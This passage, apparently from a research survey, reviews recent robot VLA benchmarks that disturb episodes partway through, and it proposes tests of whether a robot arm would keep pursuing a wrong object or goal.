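Several recent benchmarks make changes of this kind but measure whether the robot still completes its assigned task. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) runs each episode twice from the same starting state, with the same movements up to a chosen moment, then changes something in only one of the runs. The changes lowered success by 11.0 to 25.7 points across fourteen policies. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) also triggers changes during an episode, and Grant, Rothenberg and colleagues report an average loss of 26.5 points from them. LIBERO-MAX's paired design would suit the proposed test well if the experimenters moved the wrong object and counted how often the arm followed it.

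*RoboRAM* (2026) tests whether a robot works towards an outcome or follows a fixed order of steps. While the robot works, someone undoes a step or completes one early. The VLAs it compared failed to recover from these changes, as one would expect if they followed familiar sequences. This test, too, examined only the requested goal. To test for a wrong goal, an experimenter could wait until the arm has put the wrong item in the basket, take it out and put it somewhere new, and see whether the arm fetches it again.

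*Cairn* (2026) tests how π0.5 handles blocked paths, using 1,941 new scenes, about half of them with an obstacle. Its episodes begin with the object already in the gripper, so they can show whether the arm finds a way to the requested destination but not whether it would do the same for a wrong object. The clearest case of a new route is in *InfraVLA* (2026), where a mobile robot's navigation policy had to reach a traffic cone behind a bin and a plant behind two warning signs. Both times it went around the obstacle to the named object, although its training data for the task had covered no such situation. There were only two trials, and the policy was heading for the right object in both, but they show that a VLA can find a new way to its target when the path is blocked, which is the behavior the test would look for.

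So far, unfamiliar starting poses have mostly exposed a lack of skill. On LIBERO-Plus, changing the starting pose hurt OpenVLA-OFT's performance more than moving the camera or rewording the request. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) works around this weakness by moving the arm back along its own path after an error, so that the unchanged policy might succeed from an earlier pose. *DeRail* (2026) creates unusual starting poses by switching from one Goal task to another partway through, for all 90 ordered pairs, but it counts only completions of the new task. If the arm found a new way to finish the old task, *DeRail* would count that as an ordinary failure.
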